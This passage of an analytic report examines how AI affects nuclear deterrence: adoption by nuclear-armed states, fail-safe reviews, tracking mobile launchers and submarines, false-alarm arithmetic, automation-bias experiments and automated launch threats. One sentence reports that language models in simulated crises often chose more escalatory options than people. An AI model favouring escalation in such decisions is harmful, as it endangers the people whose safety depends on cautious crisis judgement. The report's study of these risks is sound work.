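| Israel | Machine learning in the war in Gaza | Fielded system, conventional forces | 2024 |

Only American entries describe 2026. The evidence for the other states is older, and they may have adopted a good deal since then. None of the rows is a confirmed case of machine learning in operational use for nuclear early warning or for sending launch orders, but this is weak reassurance because the records are so sparse and old.

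### What slows adoption

Knowing the obstacles to adoption helps an analyst judge whether an entry is plausible. SIPRI's 2024 paper lists unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack, a shortage of good data, and inadequate hardware combined with a weak national industry.

Nuclear-armed states differ widely in their access to AI hardware, researchers and funding. Russia depends on foreign suppliers for AI chips, and sanctions make it hard for North Korea to import advanced hardware. The head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, estimated in 2017 that the country had 6,000 to 6,500 AI researchers. Boulanin and colleagues compared this with the more than 10,000 people Amazon employed on its Alexa voice assistant. In 2018, Pakistan's government put about $3.3 million into AI, while one American university announced a $1 billion plan for a new AI college. A report that North Korea has a machine-learning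 early-warning system would therefore deserve more doubt than the same report about the United States.

In the United States, by contrast, leading AI companies had little reason to accept the Pentagon's slow purchasing and strict contracts. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after employees objected. The Pentagon also struggled to turn prototypes into equipment. Companies' reluctance now looks like a smaller obstacle, since defence contractors have partnered with leading AI developers.

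A state with a weak domestic industry can still adopt AI by importing it. China supplied 55 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports between 2008 and 2018, and the two countries jointly developed a combat aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues expected Pakistan to acquire recent AI through foreign technology, so an analyst who looks only at Pakistani laboratories could miss its adoption of AI.

The shortage of data also matters less for some tasks than for others. Developers can fine-tune an existing language model, adapting it to a speciality with far fewer examples than it took to build. A headquarters has plenty of old reports for fine-tuning a model to write summaries, but a warning centre has no recordings of a real nuclear attack. This may partly explain why American officials talk more readily about AI in staff work than in warning systems.

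### What a fail-safe review could document

Governments could fill many of the gaps in their own records through nuclear fail-safe reviews, in which they examine their nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to the weapons' use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that these reviews should cover AI. She calls for comprehensive, periodic and independent reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Reviewers would still need the government's permission to see the systems, so "independent" can only mean that they do not answer to the people who run the systems.

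Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions on which past reviews may have relied: that a system would behave largely as designed, that engineers could test it adequately, and that human judgement would remain central to decisions. She adds that the companies building the most advanced AI mostly know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about such AI. A review would have to bring both groups together and examine intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support as well as command and control.

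Her statement that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise is an expert claim on the scale above, and the wars she mentions, in Ukraine and Iran, were conventional. Even if she is wrong, a government that believes its nuclear systems contain no AI has good reason to review them, since a supplier might add some in a routine update.

Reviewers with full access could list every program that contains machine learning and trace where its output goes, to find out, for example, whether a conventional intelligence network feeds a nuclear warning centre. They could read test results and logs of false alarms, which outsiders almost never see. They could measure how often officers overrule the software and how long they take to decide. If the officers accepted its assessment in every exercise, even those in which testers had planted an error, the government would learn that the human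 control it had promised was weaker than it thought.

Most of the review would remain secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. A government could still disclose that it had held a review, how it defined AI and which functions the review covered. Rivals might not believe what it published, but outside analysts could replace some of the "unclear" entries in their tables with official statements. The reviewers would also have to keep their list of programs up to date, because a review held every few years would miss most changes to software that a supplier updates every month.

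## Working out the effect on a state's ability to retaliate

Suppose a record of adoption shows that a state has bought software for analysing radar images. The software endangers a rival's missiles only if the state can also carry out the rest of an attack. It has to find each missile, recognise it, follow it until a weapon arrives and then destroy it, for nearly all the rival's missiles at about the same time. An analyst therefore needs to ask how much AI helps at each step, and whether something other than AI limits what the state can do.

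### Why survivability may be eroding

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them (such as by putting missiles in reinforced silos), by hiding them, or by having so many that some will survive. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is weakening the first two methods. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, adds that arms reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third.

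In 1985, according to the brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent. The navy achieved this without machine learning, by determining a submarine's position more precisely and guiding its missiles better. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

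AI matters much more for finding hidden forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collects more kinds of signals, and gets the results to commanders faster. They argue that finding mobile forces is getting easier, but concede that it is still a major challenge. They expect the most powerful states to be able to keep their forces safe, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle.

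### Finding and hitting a mobile missile

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile, hides in a garage, tunnel or forest, and drives out to fire. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot photograph it at night or through cloud. Radar satellites can still produce an image in those conditions because they send out radio pulses and build a picture from the echoes. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* describes how the Finnish company ICEYE used such satellites to collect data for Ukraine. Intercepted radio signals can also give clues to a launcher's location.

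Software can combine these sources, for example by matching a vehicle on a radar image to a radio transmission from the same valley. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* claims that combining radar and optical images can already provide constant, "almost real-time global surveillance". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, speaking to Inside Science, questioned whether anyone could combine all this information very reliably and deliver it in time for people to act on it.

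A satellite in low orbit can see any one place for only minutes at a time, so following a truck continuously takes many satellites. MacDonald estimated how many in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He simulated constellations of radar satellites, modelled how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position, and planned attacks on the forces of an equal and a weaker opponent. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the system was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Cheaper satellites could reduce that cost. Better image recognition would not help much, because it cannot locate a truck while no satellite is taking images of the area.

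After finding a launcher, the attacker still has to hit it before it moves away. Suppose analysts take 20 minutes to confirm a sighting and plan a strike, and the missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 33 kilometres away by then. If AI cuts the 20 minutes to one, the area the launcher could be in shrinks by about 60 per cent but still covers more than 1,300 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce that area, sometimes by a lot. Almost all of the remaining delay is flight time, which AI cannot shorten. This is why Geist and Lohn's study for RAND strongly emphasises weapons based close to the launchers. A weapon that can receive a new target position in flight would also help, provided that the satellites keep the launcher in view and the link to the weapon works.

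### Submarines

Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. In the fullest recent public analysis, *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) considers passive sonar, which listens without revealing the listener, perhaps the most important near-term threat to missile submarines in waters that their own navies guard.

Sonar software classifies each sound as either a submarine or noise. Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these classifications an hour. At a million an hour, a program that wrongly reports a submarine once in ten thousand classifications would raise a hundred false alarms an hour, and the navy would have to check or ignore each one. Machine learning may improve this trade-off, but quieter submarines leave less in the recording for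 any program to find, and Stefanick doubts that better processing can make up for that. The 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic suggests how hard such submarines are to detect, even at close range.

A moving submarine can also enter water that the searcher has already covered. If a full sweep of an area takes time T, the standard formula for random search gives the chance of detection after time t as 1 − e^(−t/T). The chance is 63 per cent after time T and 95 per cent after 3T, assuming the sensor makes no mistakes within its range. After detecting the submarine, the attacker has to keep track of it, and of all the others at sea, until the order to strike.

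Other methods have their own limits:

- Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine.
- A submarine disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but only sensors nearby can measure this.
- Its wake can alter the sea surface enough for radar to detect in certain conditions. Stefanick found no available evidence that radar can reliably find and track missile submarines that are deep and slow in the open ocean.
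- An enemy diver or robot could attach a beacon to the hull. Any signal strong enough to reach the enemy could also reach the submarine's own side, which can inspect hulls and guard its ports.

A strong precedent supports Lieber and Press. During periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Stefanick agrees that American attack submarines were vastly superior then, but the US Navy's fleet of them fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and Russian submarines have become quieter. He thinks Russia's Borei class may be approaching American levels of quietness, but the evidence is thin, since it relies partly on an American general's remark about a different class.

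A missile submarine's safety depends heavily on which country operates it. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in areas known as bastions, where a hunter has less water to search but faces aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick expects new sensors and underwater drones to help the defender of a bastion first, because they are easier to install and maintain near home.

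China is the hardest case to judge. *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (Wu, 2011) found that the country's Type 094 submarine was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that other countries could use unmanned vehicles to track, trail and attack such submarines. Stefanick cites Chinese claims that later versions are quieter, and a retired US Navy intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were quiet enough that the navy could not be highly certain of finding them at the start of a crisis.

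### Drone swarms and cyberattacks

Many cheap drones could search more places at once than a few aircraft, and could attack whatever they found without waiting for a missile to arrive. Chernavskikh and Palayer note in a 2025 SIPRI paper that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. These attacks show that conventional drones can damage nuclear forces, but the airfields and the radar were at known locations. Searching for launchers deep inside a large country would require drones that can fly far, survive air defences and stay in contact. Small underwater drones cannot carry the long rows of sensors that are best at detecting faint sounds.

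A state with intact missiles can also lose its ability to retaliate if its leaders cannot send the order. An attacker could use AI to search command networks for flaws. However, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a routine update could close the flaw before the attack. States also keep several ways of sending orders, and the Soviet Union built Perimetr in case the normal ones failed. Cutting communications for an hour would only delay retaliation, unless the attacker used that hour to destroy the missiles. A cyberattack therefore adds most to a counterforce strike when the attacker can already find the weapons.

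### Forty launchers

A hypothetical state with 40 mobile launchers and no other nuclear weapons illustrates how good the tracking would have to be. If an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others, then 40 × (1 − p) launchers survive on average. The chance that none survives is p^40.

With p at 0.90, four launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1.5 per cent. Increasing p to 0.99 cuts the average to 0.4 and raises the chance that none survives to about 67 per cent. The attacker would need a p of about 0.9987, or roughly one miss in 780 attempts, to be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher.

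Assuming that each attack succeeds or fails independently favours the attacker, because every attack relies on the same satellites, software and communications links. The defender might jam the satellites or fit all its launchers with a new cover that the recognition program has never processed. Shared failure is a particular concern with machine learning, since a trick that works on the program once will probably work 40 times. Burdette (2025), who studied whether American satellites could withstand Chinese attack in a war over Taiwan, reports the conventional wisdom that conflict in space favours the side attacking satellites.

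Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole tracking system fails, in which case all 40 launchers survive. The other 90 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99.

| Assumption | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Chance that ten or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for each launcher, independent | 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 for each launcher, independent | 0.4 | 67% | Practically zero |
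| 0.99 for each launcher, with a 10% chance that tracking fails as a whole | 4.4 | 60% | 10% |

The chance of complete success falls only from 67 to 60 per cent, but the attacker now has a one in ten chance of facing the entire force. The chance that ten or more launchers survive is about twenty times as high as in the first row, although the average number of survivors is almost the same. Better sensors and weapons cannot raise the chance of complete success above 90 per cent unless they also make a shared failure less likely.

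Missile defences would help the attacker stop the few missiles left after a successful strike. If they had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each surviving missile, and each carried one warhead, the chance that no warhead lands would rise from 60 to about 83 per cent. But if tracking failed and the state fired all 40 missiles, about eight would get through. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, doubt that interceptors in space would perform well against a major power. The United States would need thousands or tens of thousands of them and have to keep replacing them, while Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

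### Why the remaining risk could still deter

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is enough. On this view, few political aims would justify an attack with a 60 per cent chance of complete success and a 10 per cent chance of losing perhaps dozens of cities. The attacker also cannot measure that 10 per cent chance, because testing the system against its own trucks in a desert reveals little about how it would perform against a rival's launchers in a war.

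This reasoning is convincing for a leader who could simply keep the peace, but weaker for one who believes the other side is about to launch. That leader compares a 10 per cent chance of facing all 40 missiles after striking first with the near certainty of facing them after waiting, and may decide to strike. The optimists' argument will not reassure the state that owns the launchers either, because its leaders would have to rely on an enemy's caution for their country's survival.

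### How the hiding side can respond

The calculation so far assumes that the state does nothing in response, but it could add decoys. If it adds 120 dummy launchers that the attacker cannot tell from the 40 real ones, the attacker has to hit 160 targets. RAND estimates that each target requires three warheads, if they are large and carried on fast missiles, so the attacker needs 480 warheads instead of 120.

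The owner can also move the launchers more often and less predictably. Herbert Lin, in a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), cites analysts who worry that AI could learn the routines that determine where launchers go when they disperse. If a crew chooses its next hiding place at random, there is no routine for AI to learn, although driving around also exposes the launcher. The state can protect its communications by adding radio links, buried cables and mobile command posts, so that an attacker has to disable all of them at once.

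Geist, who had worked on the RAND study, argues in the book that AI may do more to help the side that hides. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out his two main reasons for doubting that computers can provide complete knowledge of a battlefield.

Data can be wrong, and collecting more does not fix this. A radio signal from a forest may come from a launcher or from a transmitter that the enemy put there to mislead. An analyst, human or machine, needs some theory of which signals to distrust, and cannot get it from the signals alone because any of them could be part of the deception.

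The second comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Many arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some of these arrangements, but each new reading must also be reconciled with the data already collected. In the worst cases, the work grows faster than anyone can add computers, so the answer would arrive long after the launchers had moved.

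Lin admires the book but objects to the second argument because the worst case may never arise in a real war, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. Both objections apply to 40 trucks on a known road network. The first argument is stronger, because the hiding side controls much of what the sensors pick up. It can practise against copies of its own launchers until its decoys work, while the searcher rarely learns which of its past detections were real.

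Geist calls the tools for this "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes them as systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. These tools don't guarantee that the hider wins. Deception requires skilled people, secrecy and a good idea of what the enemy's software looks for, and a poor state may lack all of these. Deception can also confuse the hider's own commanders.

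Lin adds that it is absurd to expect a nuclear-armed state to do nothing while its forces become vulnerable. When defenders learned to shoot down ballistic missiles, the missiles' owners added multiple warheads and decoys. Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the effort to locate them as two systems that evolve together, although Bracken rates AI's usefulness to the searcher more highly than Geist does. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no armed force has shown that it can do this.

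### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Most recent specialist work concludes that states hiding their nuclear weapons have the advantage over states trying to find them, at least where arsenals are large. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduced a set of articles on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The End of MAD?* (2025), the programme of a conference on these articles, describes the project as a response to research suggesting that attackers' prospects were improving. Glaser concluded that America's prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation were "poor and declining".

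Stefanick expects the submarines of the United States, Russia and China to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. He finished his article in January 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then. That weakens any forecast about what software can do, but it hardly affects his points about noise in the sea, the size of the ocean and the number of submarine hunters.

SIPRI's 2025 paper also expects key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, but warns that smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Lieber and Press drew much the same line between strong and weak states in 2017, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree mainly about which side of that line China falls on and how fast the line is moving.

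The strongest claims are about AI that does not exist yet. ChinaTalk lists making the oceans transparent as a possible future capability. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. A much more capable AI might design better sensors or find a signal nobody has thought to look for. Somebody would still have to build and deploy the sensors, and the other side could use similar AI to design decoys.

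### What to measure

Before claiming that AI puts a deterrent at risk, an analyst needs at least a rough estimate of each of the following:

- The probability of success for the whole attack on one weapon. If there are five steps, each has to succeed 98 per cent of the time to reach 0.90 overall, and 99.8 per cent of the time to reach 0.99. A test in which software recognises 95 per cent of launchers in satellite images covers only one of those steps.
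- How many weapons the attacker can track at the same moment, and for how many hours or days.
- The rate of false alarms when the other side uses decoys, compared with the number of weapons the attacker can spare.
- Which single failures would ruin the whole attack, and how likely they are.
- How many of the surviving weapons could receive an order and get past missile defences.
- What the hiding side will have changed by the time the new sensors are in service. Comparing a rival's planned satellites for 2035 with today's launchers will exaggerate the danger.

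Outsiders can count satellites, attack submarines and known bases, map the roads, and model search and flight times from published physics. They usually cannot learn the false-alarm rate or the chance of a shared failure. Both have a large effect on the result, so outsiders should repeat the calculation with high and low values for each. In the 40-launcher example, moving p from 0.90 to 0.99 raised the chance of a perfect strike from 1.5 to 67 per cent. An analyst who cannot tell which value is closer to the truth should publish both results.

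## Working out the effect on warning and decisions in a crisis

Even if a country's weapons would survive an attack, somebody has to judge whether an alarm is real. On 26 September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He later said he had not believed the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

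Accounts differ on what he did next. According to SIPRI's June 2025 paper on AI outside nuclear systems, he chose not to report the alarm, while according to the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he reported a malfunction. Both can be true if he told his superiors about a fault but not an attack. Nobody knows whether they would have launched if he had reported an attack.

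Participants in SIPRI's workshops discussed a modern version of the incident, in which a machine-learning warning system mistakenly detects an attack and commanders have minutes to respond. Some expected operators to trust such a system too much, because it would detect launches better than older software and checking it would seem unnecessary. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", so states with weapons on alert had learned not to depend on any single system and would order a launch only after several had confirmed the attack. Boulanin and colleagues inferred that states using machine learning would probably combine systems with different algorithms and training data.

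### What a second alarm is worth

A calculation shows when the Russian expert's reply works. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The real numbers are secret, so these are invented.

Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

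If a second sensor were just as good and made its mistakes independently, about 98 of the 100 attacks would set off both sensors, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only once. Alarms from both would therefore mean an attack about 99 per cent of the time, which is why cross-checking is so useful.

But suppose that one false alarm in ten affects both sensors, because their software was trained on the same simulated attacks. Both would then give false alarms on about 1,000 days. When both sensors raised an alarm, there would be a real attack only about 9 per cent of the time.

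| Chance of an attack on a given day | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (peacetime) | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| One in 10,000 (serious crisis) | 50% | 99.99% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 (war seems close) | 91% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

The Russian expert's argument holds for two sensors that work in physically different ways. A satellite that detects heat and a radar that tracks objects are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The argument is much weaker for two machine-learning programs, even if they have different designers. Both depend on simulated attacks, and the people who write the simulations may share wrong assumptions. Software that merges satellite and radar data before an officer sees either could also turn two separate checks into one.

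If such incidents happen all the time, as he says, independence between sensors is even more important. If each sensor gave a false alarm every hundred days, even two independent alarms in peacetime would indicate a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time.

The lower rows show a higher chance that an alarm in a crisis is real, but false alarms probably also become more common when both sides move their forces and try to jam each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common in the middle row, two alarms with the shared fault would mean an attack only about half the time. The chance in the first column is a leader's estimate, which may be wrong. If the true chance is one in a million but the leader believes it is one in 1,000, the leader will treat a warning that deserves 9 per cent confidence as 99 per cent certain.

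The same calculation can include Petrov's doubt about the five missiles. In the middle row, one alarm means an attack half the time. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few, the probability of an attack falls from 50 to about 1 per cent. Warning software could make the same inference, but only if its designers had thought of it beforehand.

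### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

The usual example of distrust of automation is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. Officers in a nuclear warning centre could make the same error by dismissing software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

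People who supervise a machine can also lose track of what it is doing, and then cannot understand a problem in time to take over. Boulanin and colleagues call this the out-of-the-loop problem and cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which twice fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Three people died in these accidents, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute to both machine error and an organisation that habitually relied on automated settings. In real accidents, loss of awareness and automation bias are hard to separate, because someone who trusts a machine has little reason to keep watching it.

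One workshop expert concluded that the people who run early warning should not also authorise a launch. This separation would help if those authorising the launch receive more than the warning team's conclusion. In a 2025 report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) described concern among its scientific advisers that keeping a "human in the loop" might be necessary but insufficient.

Trust also changes as a technology matures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early period of hype, when people think a system is better than it is, and a possible later period when it works better than people believe. A warning program could therefore be most dangerous when it is new. If it then gave a false alarm that became well known, officers might distrust even an improved version.

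### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, to test how people respond to advice from AI. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

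Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they find out more. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible.

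Kahn and colleagues addressed this by separating good advice from bad. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

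The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians in only the rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. It comes from 1,592 civilian rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which civilians received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

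The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had more training in technology than the civilians and scored higher on questions about AI. They were also volunteers, and they took the survey three years later, when many more people had used AI tools. A result that had nothing to do with AI may matter more for warning centres. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they believed their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed testing was still under way. This is sensible if the claim about testing is true, but officers in a warning centre would have to take such a claim on trust, because nobody can test the software on a real attack.

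Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in a warning centre. The AI in the survey was often wrong, whereas warning software would be right on almost every quiet day for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate. The survey also could not show whether people miss a danger because the machine gives no alert. Participants faced no consequences for misidentifying a picture of an aircraft, so they may have been more or less careful than they would be in a real crisis.

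### Fast conventional fighting

AI is already speeding up conventional war. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using a targeting program called Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the program reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

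According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, this speed could make leaders fear losing a conventional war before they had time to think about nuclear weapons, or dying before they could give an order. They might respond by authorising commanders in advance to launch, or by adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick intuition than careful reasoning. SIPRI's June 2025 paper describes this as especially relevant to Russia and the United States, which can launch some of their weapons within minutes.

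The evidence for the first half of this argument is much stronger than for the second. Maven shortened the time needed to choose and approve targets, but that doesn't mean leaders had less time to decide whether to widen the war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of how the leaders of a nuclear-armed state would react to such an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* itself predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. If that is right, fast conventional war is most dangerous for states whose nuclear forces are already vulnerable.

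### Advice from software outside the nuclear forces

SIPRI's June 2025 paper divides military decision-support systems by what they do. Descriptive systems organise information, predictive systems estimate what may happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend actions. One program can do all three.

Suppose satellite images show six missile trucks leaving a base in a neighbouring country. A descriptive program marks the trucks on a map. A predictive program also estimates a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour will attack within two days, and a prescriptive program recommends bombing the road before the trucks disperse. Even if the map is accurate, the neighbour may have moved the trucks because it feared an attack and wanted to protect its missiles. Bombing the road would then confirm that fear.

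The paper borrows a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as what another government intends. AI can predict where a missile will land because its flight follows physical laws, but it has no comparable basis for predicting whether a frightened president will back down. People also misjudge intentions, but an analyst can explain a guess and say how unsure it is, whereas a bare figure of 70 per cent from an AI system looks like a measurement.

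A commander may have to accept or reject a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, and even a commander who understands how the program works may not have time to check the data. Assistants that answer in fluent language may add to the problem, since people easily overestimate what such systems can do. In one set of simulated crises, language models also often chose more escalatory options than people did. The SIPRI paper therefore argues that the main danger is that people could lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement, even if they remain formally in charge. The argument is plausible, but apart from older cases such as Patriot, there is little evidence yet of how commanders use these systems in a crisis between nuclear-armed states.

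### A misread drone and a forged video

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways a drone could cause inadvertent escalation. The other side might mistake a surveillance drone for an armed one, or might suspect that a drone with a conventional weapon carries a nuclear one. An autonomous drone adds to the risk because a state may send it to places too dangerous for a crew.

In one workshop scenario, an American ally loses a drone near Murmansk. Russian underwater sensors detect an object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States sees this and raises its own alert level. The ally never told Washington about the loss, so even an honest American denial would mislead Russia.

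Misreading a drone is unlikely on its own to start a nuclear war, and workshop participants agreed. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, without serious damage to relations. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far worse. Drones can therefore make encounters less dangerous if the other side knows it is dealing with a drone. It may not know this under water, where sensors identify objects poorly and governments have few ways to signal their intentions.

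Forged media could deceive a government even if none of its software is faulty. Boulanin and colleagues describe a scenario by the security analyst Mark Fitzpatrick in which someone fakes evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. People on social media ask whether the United States will retaliate with nuclear weapons. More forgeries then show American nuclear forces going on high alert, and other nuclear-armed states raise their own alert levels.

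In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues thought such a campaign would require considerable technical skill. It requires much less now that anyone can buy software that produces realistic video from a written description. Their other main reason for doubt was that nuclear-armed states should have enough intelligence resources to discredit a fake eventually. This still seems right, but they may not do so in time. A forged video can add to the danger without persuading a leader to launch anything. If it raises the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 10,000 for a single evening, a false alarm during those hours will look fifty times as credible.

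### Striking first on purpose

Participants in SIPRI's workshops also considered whether a state might launch a preventive nuclear strike because AI had predicted an enemy attack. A Russian expert pointed out that designers would have to train a predictive program on wargames, and would probably build their own country's assumptions about the enemy into it. Participants doubted that any government would act on such a prediction alone, and expected leaders to look for confirmation from spies or wait until sensors detected a launch.

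They are probably right that no government would strike on a prediction alone. But a prediction could raise the leader's estimate of the danger, as the forged video did, and make the next alarm more believable. It could also lead intelligence services to search harder for signs of an attack, and ambiguous signs are easy to find in a crisis. Some participants found it more credible that a state would use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat by an opponent whose conventional forces AI had strengthened.

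A government might also automate its nuclear forces to win a confrontation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically removes the leader's chance to back down, which could make the threat more credible.

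Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on a sample of British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made a nuclear threat, with or without an automated launch system. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or made people more willing to back down, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". An earlier version of the study appeared as *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

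In a survey, participants accept that the machine exists because the researchers tell them so. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince its opponents that the machine was on and that nobody could turn it off. The threat would be no stronger than before if a leader could still turn the machine off, but if nobody could, Russia would face the full risk of a false alarm. Suppose the machine fires after two alarms from the peacetime sensors described earlier, and a tenth of the sensors' false alarms are shared. Over a 30-day crisis, it would have about a one in 3,300 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, or one in 330 if false alarms became ten times as common.

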